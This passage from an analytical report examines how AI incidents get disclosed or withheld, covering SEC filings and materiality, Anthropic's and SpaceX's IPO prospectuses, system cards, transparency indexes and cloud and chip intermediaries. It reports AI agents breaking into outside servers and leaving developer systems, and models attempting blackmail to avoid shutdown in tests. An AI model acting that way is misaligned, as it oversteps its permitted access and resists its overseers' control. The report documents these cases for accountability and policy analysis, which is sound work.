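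Outsiders also can't tell from the dates who made the decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's foundation must answer for the handling of the Hugging Face incident, because safety and security are the one area where the nonprofit kept full control after the 2025 reorganisation. To test whether that control affected disclosure, outsiders would need to know when the foundation's safety committee heard of the late-May warning, the wiki and the Medicare breach, and whether it asked management to disclose them. The same question applies to Anthropic's trustees.

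## What filings, system cards and published research leave out

Most of the dated incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which was publicly traded at the time. Publicly traded companies must file regular reports on their business with the SEC, and they risk lawsuits if those reports mislead investors. Researchers can therefore take a large sample of known incidents and check how many these companies mentioned in their filings.

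### 307 incidents at 21 companies

In a 2026 study in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence*, Chincholikar and Chawla sorted 307 AI incidents at 21 listed US companies by how closely the companies' filings matched each one.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A specific description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of risk | 278 | 90.6% |
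| Nothing that matched | 22 | 7.2% |

Suppose a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice. In its annual filing, the company could describe the incident specifically or mention only its legal consequence, the customer's lawsuit. It could also warn only in general terms that AI products can produce harmful answers, which would not tell investors that the incident had happened.

A vague warning matches more incidents than a precise one, so the number of incidents in the general category depends heavily on how vague the warnings are. With about 15 incidents per company in the sample, one broad sentence in one filing could account for a dozen matches. The split between the 278 incidents and the 22 is therefore weak evidence of which companies were more candid.

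*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), a study of more than 30,000 annual filings on the SEC's Form 10-K, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. The mentions were often generic.

Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) describes a similar trend in the S&P 500, where companies in every industry mentioned AI by 2024 and more of the mentions were in risk sections. As more companies add such warnings, more incidents will fit general warnings, but investors will not learn of any more incidents.

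Only seven of the 307 incidents (2.3%) left a specific trace in the filings. The sample includes only incidents that outsiders already knew about, and companies have no general duty to tell investors about every AI incident. If securities law required disclosure of only seven of the 307, the companies may have complied fully, but if it required disclosure of 70, they disclosed at most a tenth of what they should have. The four totals fit either case, so they don't establish that any company unlawfully withheld incidents.

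The sample also leaves out the companies with the best-documented agent incidents, because OpenAI has never been listed and Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026.

### Materiality and the size of the company

Under securities law, whether investors must be told a fact depends on whether it is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that judges should weigh the probability of an event that may never happen against its magnitude. A 1% chance of a $10 billion penalty has an expected cost of $100 million, which could be material to a small company.

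Whether a loss is material depends heavily on the company's size. A $50 million loss is 10% of the profit of a company that earns $500 million a year, but 0.05% of the profit of one that earns $100 billion, roughly what Alphabet earned in 2024. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% of profit is probably immaterial. Applied to losses, that threshold is $25 million for the smaller company and $5 billion for the larger one.

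Market concentration can reduce disclosure even if nobody becomes more secretive. Suppose ten AI companies each make $500 million in profit, and an incident costs one of them $50 million. That company has lost 10% of its profit and would probably have to tell investors. If the ten merged, the same incident would cost 1% of the combined profit, and the merged company might lawfully leave it out of its filings. SpaceX's acquisition of xAI could have a similar effect, since a loss that would be serious for xAI alone may be minor for a company that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

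This effect applies only to losses of a fixed amount, such as compensation for one victim. If an incident drives away 2% of a company's customers, the loss is about as material at any size because it grows with the company. Whether a loss is material also depends on the measure of profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating income in the first half of 2026 was $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so a $50 million loss would have been about 3% of it. Anthropic's net loss over the same months was $80.7 billion, mostly because of an accounting adjustment to its financing, and a percentage of that figure would mean very little.

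SEC staff warned companies in 1999, in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, not to rely on percentages alone. The bulletin is about errors in financial statements. It lists circumstances in which a small error can be material, including when it:

- hides a change in the trend of earnings or a failure to meet analysts' expectations;
- turns a loss into a profit;
- concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important;
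- affects compliance with regulations or loan agreements;
- increases managers' pay;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

When the SEC adopted rules on cybersecurity incidents in 2023, it told companies to consider harm to their reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the possibility of lawsuits or investigations, when judging whether an incident is material. A break-in by an AI agent that cost its developer almost nothing could therefore still be material if large customers cancelled their contracts. But materiality depends on what is important to investors, so an incident can ruin the person it harms and still not be material.

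The rules on lawsuits also favour large companies. A listed company must describe material legal proceedings, but it can generally omit a claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets, such as cash and money that customers owe it. Under that rule, a company with $100 billion of current assets could leave out a $10 billion claim. Accounting standards may still require it to disclose a material loss that is reasonably possible. The 10% rule may be one reason so few of the 307 incidents appeared through their legal consequences.

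### The four-business-day rule

Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular filings. Since December 2023, they have had to use it to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. They must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. A company that discovers a breach on 1 June and reasonably takes three weeks to assess it could therefore publish in late June and still comply. The US attorney general can allow a longer delay if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

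The rule is poorly suited to AI agents because it concerns threats to the listed company's own systems and data. When an AI company's agent breaks into another firm's server, the other firm suffers the cybersecurity incident. If both were listed, the victim might have to file within four days while the developer had no duty under this rule. The rule might also cover the developer if the agent had endangered the developer's own systems while leaving them, as OpenAI's agents may have done when they caused an outage in July 2026.

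There is no equivalent item for AI incidents outside cybersecurity, such as a chatbot giving harmful advice. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding one in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. They also want Congress to reverse 2012 changes that let large private companies avoid public reporting, which would bring companies like OpenAI under the same rules.

### A bug that Google kept out of its filings

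Securities litigation has produced at least one well-documented case, unrelated to AI, in which a large technology company knew of a problem and kept it out of its filings. In March 2018, Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had let outside developers see private profile data. According to the court record, Google's lawyers and policy staff warned senior executives that disclosure would bring immediate attention from regulators. In its next two quarterly filings, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed.

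*The Wall Street Journal* revealed the fault in October 2018. Google said that it had found no evidence of misuse and that up to 500,000 accounts might have been affected. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that shareholders could sue, because warning that a problem might occur can mislead investors if the problem has already occurred. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing.

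This case has a written record of what the company knew and when, which the totals for the 307 incidents lack. Alphabet's general warnings about privacy failures also show how such language can hide a specific event. Shareholders learned of the memo only because someone leaked its contents to the press.

### What Anthropic told investors before listing

A stock-market listing should be a good time to look for undisclosed incidents, because American law is especially strict about what companies tell the first public buyers of their shares. In ordinary trading, a company does not commit securities fraud merely by saying nothing about a subject, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). But under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement omits a material fact that the rules required or that was needed to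 keep other statements from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the SEC on 1 June and published a revised version on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026), and trading began the next day.

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes far more space to risk than most companies' filings do. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. SpaceX's S-1 had 38, and *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* gives an average of 13 for recent filings by Fortune 500 companies. But length is a poor measure of candour. Companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, as Jay Ritter, a specialist in stock-market listings, noted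 in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A long list also protects a company from later claims that it failed to warn investors.

Anthropic did refer to real incidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company described how a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations in September 2025. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic also cited recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of unintended results when AI acts with more freedom. These were presumably the breaches its models committed during tests.

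The table compares the main incidents and risks in the two companies' prospectuses with what the public already knew.

| Incident or risk | What was already public | What the company told investors |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored misuse of Claude Code | Anthropic published an account in November 2025 | Anthropic described the incident and the number of targets |
| Claude models entering outside systems | Anthropic disclosed three breaches in July 2026 and a fourth in September | Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents |
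| Models trying to avoid shutdown, including by blackmail | Anthropic published test results in May 2025 | Anthropic warned that its models could behave this way |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Press reports and official investigations from early 2026 | SpaceX mentioned allegations, investigations and lost access to markets |

None of these press accounts mentions a safety incident that the public first learned about from the S-1. The blogger thezvi, who read the document closely, lists none among his ten main findings either. He argues that Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary. His complaint is about emphasis, and Anthropic may still have included every incident it considered material.

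International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic said in its S-1 that it might be unable to get insurance for damages from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned that an incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. That risk gives investors with stakes in several developers a reason to prefer that incidents go undisclosed.

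In *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a draft of Anthropic's IPO filing for Reuters in September and found no figure for spending on safety research. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said publicly that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week. Anthropic must know roughly what it spends, so it chose to leave the figure out, but a missing budget figure doesn't show whether it hid any incidents.

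### Preparing for a listing

Anthropic's plans to list its shares may have influenced its disclosures well before the S-1 became public. It began searching its old test runs in July, seven weeks after submitting its confidential draft, and it disclosed the Philadelphia tip and the visa forms 17 days before it published the S-1. A company preparing to list has a strong reason to look for incidents and announce them. If an undisclosed breach had come out shortly after trading began and the share price had fallen, buyers could have sued.

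Anthropic's planned listing may help explain why it voluntarily disclosed incidents faster than OpenAI, which had ruled out a listing in 2026. But the timing also fits other explanations for Anthropic's search, including its stated mission and the questions that followed OpenAI's disclosure in July. No published document shows that the planned listing was a reason for the search. If it was, the incentive may weaken now that Anthropic has sold its shares, because section 11 applies to the registration statement and not to every later failure to disclose.

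Anthropic's first annual and quarterly filings as a listed company will be a better test. If it continues to disclose incidents on its website but describes them to investors only in general terms, it will resemble the 21 companies in the *Frontiers* study.

### What SpaceX said about Grok

The comparison with SpaceX involves different kinds of incident. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people, some of them minors, and the images appeared on the social network X. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million. Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* describes the investigations that followed in several countries.

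Reuters saw SpaceX's draft prospectus in April 2026, a month before the public version. In the draft, SpaceX told investors about "allegations" that people had used its AI products to make explicit images without consent or to show children in sexualised contexts. It warned that investigations could cause it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past", and gave an inquiry by Ireland's Data Protection Commission as an example. Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok in January.

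The press had already reported much more than this. xAI had announced restrictions in January, and Musk had said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. In February, Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised images after users told it that the people shown did not consent. The passages Reuters quotes treat the images mainly as a legal and commercial risk, with no estimate of how many there were or how well xAI's restrictions worked.

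xAI could probably have estimated both from its own records, but Reuters does not establish whether it had done so. A prospectus also has to explain risks to an investment and is not meant to be a full history of an incident. The SpaceX evidence therefore shows a gap between the filing and the public record, but not that SpaceX concealed a finding.

### System cards that came late or not at all

Filings are written for investors, who mostly want to know how a risk could affect the company. A system card, which Google calls a model card, is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. In July 2023, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers promised the White House they would publish such reports for significant new models. Several releases in 2025 raised doubts about whether developers were keeping that promise.

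Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 and published a model card on 16 April, 22 days later. TechCrunch reported that Google considered the first version experimental and planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. Google also told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model's safety. It therefore withheld at least some results from users, though only for about three weeks and with a publicly stated reason.

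xAI took longer with Grok 4, which it launched on 9 July 2025. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company on safety, said soon afterwards that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card on 20 August, 42 days after the launch. If Hendrycks was right, xAI also knew results that it had not yet published.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and did not need a separate card. This is weaker evidence of withholding, because it does not show what tests OpenAI had run or what it had found. It does show that a voluntary promise lets the company decide that a model is too experimental or not advanced enough to qualify. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish some of this information when they release a new frontier model.

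A system card published on time can still be incomplete. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 on the day of the model's release in May 2025 and included unflattering results, such as the model's attempts at blackmail in a fictional scenario. These results showed that Anthropic was willing to publish bad news, but readers could not tell which other tests it had run. As in Dye's model of disclosure, they could not draw conclusions from what the company left out without knowing what evidence it had.

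### Transparency and safety scores

Two projects score companies on a wider range of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The large frontier developers scored in the middle.

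The fall in the average score overstates how much individual companies changed, because Wan and colleagues replaced some of the indicators and added companies, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. This kind of index also weights every item equally, so describing a model's licence counts as much as disclosing how often the model causes harm.

Companies scored especially low on disclosing their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release. A developer must know roughly how much computing power it used to train a model, so if it doesn't publish a figure, it is withholding one. But it may not know how the model affected people's health or jobs, so it may have nothing to report. Neither omission is necessarily illegal, and a company may withhold its computing figures to keep them from competitors rather than to hide a danger.

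The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rates companies on how they behave as well as what they publish. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts reviewed 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and gave each company grades. The institute drew on public documents and a survey of the companies.

| Company | Overall grade, December 2025 |
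|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai | D |
| Meta | D |
| DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. The grades depend on the experts' judgement and predate the agent incidents of 2026. A company can get a low grade because it lacks a safety practice or because it has one but has not shown it to the institute, so readers cannot use the index to tell poor safety from poor disclosure.

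Among the American developers, founder-controlled xAI and Meta have lower grades than OpenAI and Anthropic, as one would expect if concentrated control reduced openness. But founders also control Google DeepMind's parent, and Google DeepMind scored much higher than xAI and Meta. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, all scored D or lower, and they operate under different laws. There are too few companies to tell from the grades whether control, country or something else explains the differences.

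### What company researchers publish

Companies also disclose risks through research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 and found that 1,178, or about one in eight, were about safety or reliability. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities.

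Corporate research had increasingly focused on work done before release, such as testing models and making them follow instructions. Problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias, had received less attention. The researchers also found gaps in work on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasive or addictive features, and copyright.

Companies have an advantage over universities on these topics because they hold the records of how people use their products. Bad results on these topics could also lead to lawsuits. Even so, the count shows only that the papers are absent. A company may not have done the research, may have kept it internal, or may have published it in a blog post or system card that a count of papers can miss. Priorities could also have changed because researchers thought that testing more capable models was urgent.

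Evidence that a company withheld research has to come from people who saw the research. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers about generative AI that the company considered strategic could face a six-month embargo. One researcher said the company had blocked a paper revealing weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might seem hostile to a competitor.

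Google DeepMind denied blocking papers about security weaknesses and said it routinely published them under a policy of first giving the affected company time to fix the problem. The two accounts of the ChatGPT paper conflict, and outsiders cannot resolve the conflict without the draft and the record of its review. The reported embargo is firmer evidence because several researchers described the stricter rules, but it seems to have been meant mainly to protect commercial secrets. It could delay a safety finding even if no one intended to hide a danger.

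In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy, such as job losses. At least two members of the company's economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote to colleagues that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. After Cunningham left, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them. Neither response confirms or denies that some findings went unpublished. Cunningham's message is direct evidence of how one researcher saw the pressure on the team, while the broader claim rests on anonymous sources. This evidence does not show that OpenAI suppressed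 tests of dangerous capabilities, and the company did publish some unfavourable safety findings in 2026, including its July account of how a model built for long tasks had failed.

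## Owners of computing power and distribution channels

When a developer does not disclose an incident, other companies may have their own evidence of it. Most frontier models run on another company's chips, often in rented data centres, and reach users through cloud services, app stores and social networks. But several of these intermediaries also own shares in the developers, sell to them or compete with them, which can give them their own reasons not to disclose incidents.

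### What an intermediary can observe

Each kind of intermediary has only part of the evidence.

| Intermediary | What it can usually observe | What it usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Which customer rented which machines, how heavily it used them, and which outside addresses they contacted | What an agent's instructions were, or the content of encrypted traffic |
| Chip supplier | Who bought the chips, and sometimes where they are | What the chips are computing |
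| Model-hosting site | Uploads, downloads and activity on its own servers | What a downloaded model does on someone else's computer |
| App store | The app itself, its reviews and complaints about it | Conversations inside the app |
| Social network | Public posts, account records and users' complaints | What a chatbot does elsewhere, unless the same group runs it |

Chip suppliers know the least about incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. These checks could show that someone had smuggled a chip abroad, but not that an AI agent running on it had broken into a server.

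How much a cloud provider can observe depends on what it sells. If a developer rents machines and runs its own software, the provider normally has no need to inspect what runs on them, and the developer can encrypt its data. If the provider sells access to a model, its systems process every prompt and answer. In 2025, Amazon said in its documentation for Bedrock, a service of this kind, that the models' developers could not see customers' prompts or the service's logs. A developer might therefore know less than the customer about an incident on Bedrock. Amazon also said that it did not store prompts by default, so the customer might have the only record. Microsoft's equivalent service could keep prompts for up to 30 days to check for abuse, although some customers could get an exemption.

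In the German wiki incident, nearly all the edits came from Microsoft's Azure service, so Microsoft could probably have used its records to identify the customer making them. It would still have needed OpenAI's records to learn what the agents were trying to do.

### Four ways to affect disclosure

An intermediary that holds the logs can decide whether anyone else learns what is in them. No public case shows a cloud provider finding an AI safety incident in its logs and hiding it, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone at Microsoft checked the wiki traffic. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported a case of private notification. The previous autumn, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed accounts taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, and they believed the accounts were linked to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Microsoft told OpenAI, and the public learned of it months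 later from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. This was suspected misuse by people rather than a model exceeding its limits, but Microsoft could handle a safety incident the same way.

Cloud contracts also commonly forbid customers to share the provider's non-public information, which could include its private explanation of a fault, but customers can usually still describe what happened to their own systems. The best precedent comes from database software. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in the 1980s that made Oracle's product look slow, Oracle and other companies began forbidding customers to publish performance tests without permission. No one has documented a cloud provider using a contract to stop a customer from disclosing an AI incident, though a strict enough contract might also forbid the customer to mention the restriction.

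An intermediary that has invested in a developer may lose money if the developer's failures become public. The closest documented case involves Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer who found in December 2023 that OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, could produce violent and sexual images despite its safeguards. Jones said that he reported this internally and then published a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, and that Microsoft's legal department told him to delete it. Both companies said that his technique did not bypass their safety systems. If his account is right, a major investor in OpenAI suppressed a public warning about one of its products. The investment may not have been the reason, since Microsoft also sold products based on the model and was Jones's employer.

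There is better evidence that companies have withdrawn access from critics and competitors. In 2023 X ended most free access to its data and sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had collected posts for research critical of the company. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. That dispute was about hate speech, but researchers need the same kind of access to study AI incidents on a social network.

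Developers have cut off competitors for commercial reasons. OpenAI said in 2026 that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor because it could not be sure that Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, would honour its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Cursor's staff would then have fewer chances to notice faults in OpenAI's models, although nothing suggests that this was OpenAI's aim. Such bans can exempt safety testing. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025, it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

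### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. If a similar break-in happened after Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face, the victim would belong to one of OpenAI's largest investors.

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Department of Justice has asked how the deal would affect competition, including whether it would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. These inquiries are not evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

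Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic a few months earlier, according to Mint's *How Nvidia’s investment juggernaut can jump from big to enormous*. Nvidia also owns shares in SpaceX. Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026) reports that Nvidia's stakes in private companies had reached $65.5 billion by November, nearly three times their value in January. Nvidia has also guaranteed $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, so it might have to pay if OpenAI could not.

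If Hugging Face's account of another break-in cut OpenAI's value by 5%, Nvidia would lose $1.5 billion on its original $30 billion investment. That is about 12% of what Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face. Hugging Face doesn't have to consider such a loss under its current owners.

Nvidia also has a reason to welcome bad news about OpenAI and other developers that don't release their models for download. An investment manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) estimates that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. He argues that Nvidia wants more competition among model makers so that it has more customers for its chips. News of a failure at OpenAI could send some users to open models on Hugging Face, which also run on Nvidia's chips. It is therefore hard to predict whether Nvidia would gain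 or lose from a particular disclosure.

In its announcement, Nvidia promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder and would not require developers to use Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face will also keep its brand and leadership, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia’s Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models* (2026). Nvidia did not promise in the announcement that Hugging Face's security staff could publicly disclose an incident without Nvidia's approval. The announcement came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later. His absence showed that Hugging Face's independence could depend on who runs Nvidia.

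Most published concerns are about competition. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Axios that the purchase would let Nvidia see which models and datasets were becoming popular weeks before the technology press reported it. *It's Official* (Lilly, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". There is no documented case of Nvidia restricting what Hugging Face discloses, so for now the concern about disclosure rests on Nvidia's incentive to do so.

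Hugging Face is a private company, so the SEC's four-business-day rule did not apply to it in July. After the purchase, Nvidia, as a listed company, would have to disclose a break-in at Hugging Face to investors if it was material to Nvidia. But a break-in that would be disastrous for Hugging Face might be immaterial to Nvidia, which had revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

### X and Grok

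SpaceX owns both X and xAI, which builds Grok. Yet this combination initially made Grok's failures easier to notice. When people asked Grok on X to undress women in photographs, it often posted the results publicly, where victims could find them and journalists could count them. On 2 January 2026, Reuters found 102 public requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis, and Grok fully complied with at least 21. Outsiders could have counted few of these exchanges if they had taken place in a private chatbot.

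The estimate of 3 million sexualised images came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that X had sued. Its researchers examined a sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X over 11 days. They estimated that around 23,000 of the 4.6 million, or 0.5%, were sexualised images of children, which corresponds to about 100 images in the sample. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least" 23,000, but an estimate from a sample could also be too high.

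The group's figures cover only what Grok posted on X. People could also make images privately in the Grok app, where outsiders could see only material that users had shared or someone had archived. xAI's records could show how much the researchers missed.

dawn.fi's *X taipui EU:n ehtoihin sakkojen jälkeen* (2026) reports that X had restricted researchers' access to its data and tried to charge for it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give eligible researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly for obstructing this access. The finding, made just before the flood of Grok images, is the clearest official evidence that X limited what outsiders could learn.

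In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to give eligible researchers free access and lift its ban on them collecting public posts automatically. An EU advisory board thought the plan was insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X had six months to make the changes and then had to submit an independent audit. X is challenging the fine in court, and the US government has applied to support it (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Even full access to X's public posts would not show researchers what people did in the Grok app.

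The Commission opened a separate investigation into Grok in January 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle published her article. The Act requires X to assess the risks its service creates, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it to be covered.

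If she is right, X failed to meet a duty. If the Commission decides that X could leave Grok out, no rule required X to cover it in those reports. Neither outcome would show that X had hidden incidents it knew about, because a risk assessment covers what might go wrong and doesn't have to list past incidents.

The UK regulator, Ofcom, also began investigating X in January. In October, it said it had used its formal powers to gather evidence about X's risk assessments, reporting tools and moderation decisions. It had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had meanwhile stopped UK users from making or viewing pornographic content in the separate Grok app.

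During the investigation, Ofcom also found that accounts that had not passed an age check could view some pornography on X. X changed its service after Ofcom raised the matter. Ofcom's update does not establish whether X already knew about the problem, but the discovery shows that a regulator with legal powers can find faults it did not set out to find.

### Cloud companies that invest in developers

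Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to models from developers in which they have invested. Most of their contracts with those developers are confidential, but a US Federal Trade Commission staff study from January 2025 describes some of the terms. The study examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year earlier, the FTC had ordered the five companies to provide information about them.

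FTC staff found that the cloud companies that invested in AI developers could receive sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. In some partnerships, the cloud companies had rights to be consulted or to exercise some control, and developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The staff were concerned that these terms could harm competition. They did not study safety incidents, but a partner that receives confidential technical information could also learn of a failure before the public does.

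Microsoft has had unusually close access to OpenAI. Terms announced in October 2025 gave it rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to confidential research methods for a shorter period. If Keach Hagey's account of the GPT-4 test in India is right, some of Microsoft's staff knew about that test before OpenAI's independent directors did.

Anthropic depends on several companies. Amazon and Google each own more than a tenth of it. Microsoft has agreed to invest, and Nvidia describes its own investment as part of a partnership in which Claude runs on Nvidia systems in Microsoft's cloud. All three of Anthropic's main cloud providers and one of its chip suppliers would therefore lose money if an incident reduced Anthropic's value. But Anthropic can move work between clouds, so no single provider can easily force it to keep quiet about an incident.

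The companies' announcements of these partnerships include no requirement that the cloud provider publish safety incidents. The confidential contracts might require partners to tell each other about incidents, or forbid them to tell anyone else. *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies concentrated computing power as a hazard that has not yet caused a specific incident. The hazard it describes is that owners could restrict access to computing power, but the evidence about cloud partners and disclosure similarly shows a possible risk without a specific case.

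### Why large intermediaries might increase disclosure

Large intermediaries can also make incidents harder to hide. They employ security teams that small customers cannot afford, and they can notice patterns across thousands of accounts. A cloud company that conceals a dangerous agent risks losing customers whom the agent later harms. Hugging Face's announcement of the July break-in is the best example from 2026.

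In an example with invented percentages, a developer has a 30% chance of disclosing an incident, and each of five intermediaries independently has a 10% chance of detecting and publishing it. The chance that all six stay silent is 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or 41%, so the incident has a 59% chance of becoming public. If the intermediaries publish only when the developer does, that chance falls to 30%. The intermediaries' investments matter because five companies add little protection against secrecy if they all lose money from the same disclosure.

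Intermediaries may also protect customers without informing the public. A cloud provider can block an agent and privately warn the affected account holders, which might prevent further harm. But the warning would not reach people without an account, and several victims in 2026 were not customers of the developer whose agents reached them.

Even a formal report can be of little use if it omits information that investigators need. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that a US clearing house for reports of child abuse material had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, mostly from Amazon. Amazon had found the material in data it had collected to train AI, but it did not say where the data came from, so the clearing house could not act on the reports.

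### Making compute providers report

Most proposals to require reporting from compute providers are designed to detect large training runs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers identify customers who rent enough computing power to train an advanced model. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not completed the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement.

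A provider can estimate the size of a training run without reading the customer's data:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a customer uses 40% of that capacity. About 32,000 chips would take 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that US policy has used for frontier models. A provider would easily notice a customer renting that many chips.

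An agent can cause an incident using far less computation. If the copy of Claude in the longest of Anthropic's July incidents had used eight such chips for its 34 hours, it would have performed about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 250,000 times fewer than the threshold. A provider could therefore report every large training run without catching any of these incidents.

To find incidents itself, a provider would have to inspect what its customers' agents were doing. This would expose medical records, legal advice and trade secrets to the provider, which may also compete with the customer. US law limits when a provider may voluntarily give the contents of customers' communications to the government, with exceptions for emergencies. Encryption can prevent inspection. The provider would also raise false alarms, since an authorised security test and a real break-in can look much the same from outside.

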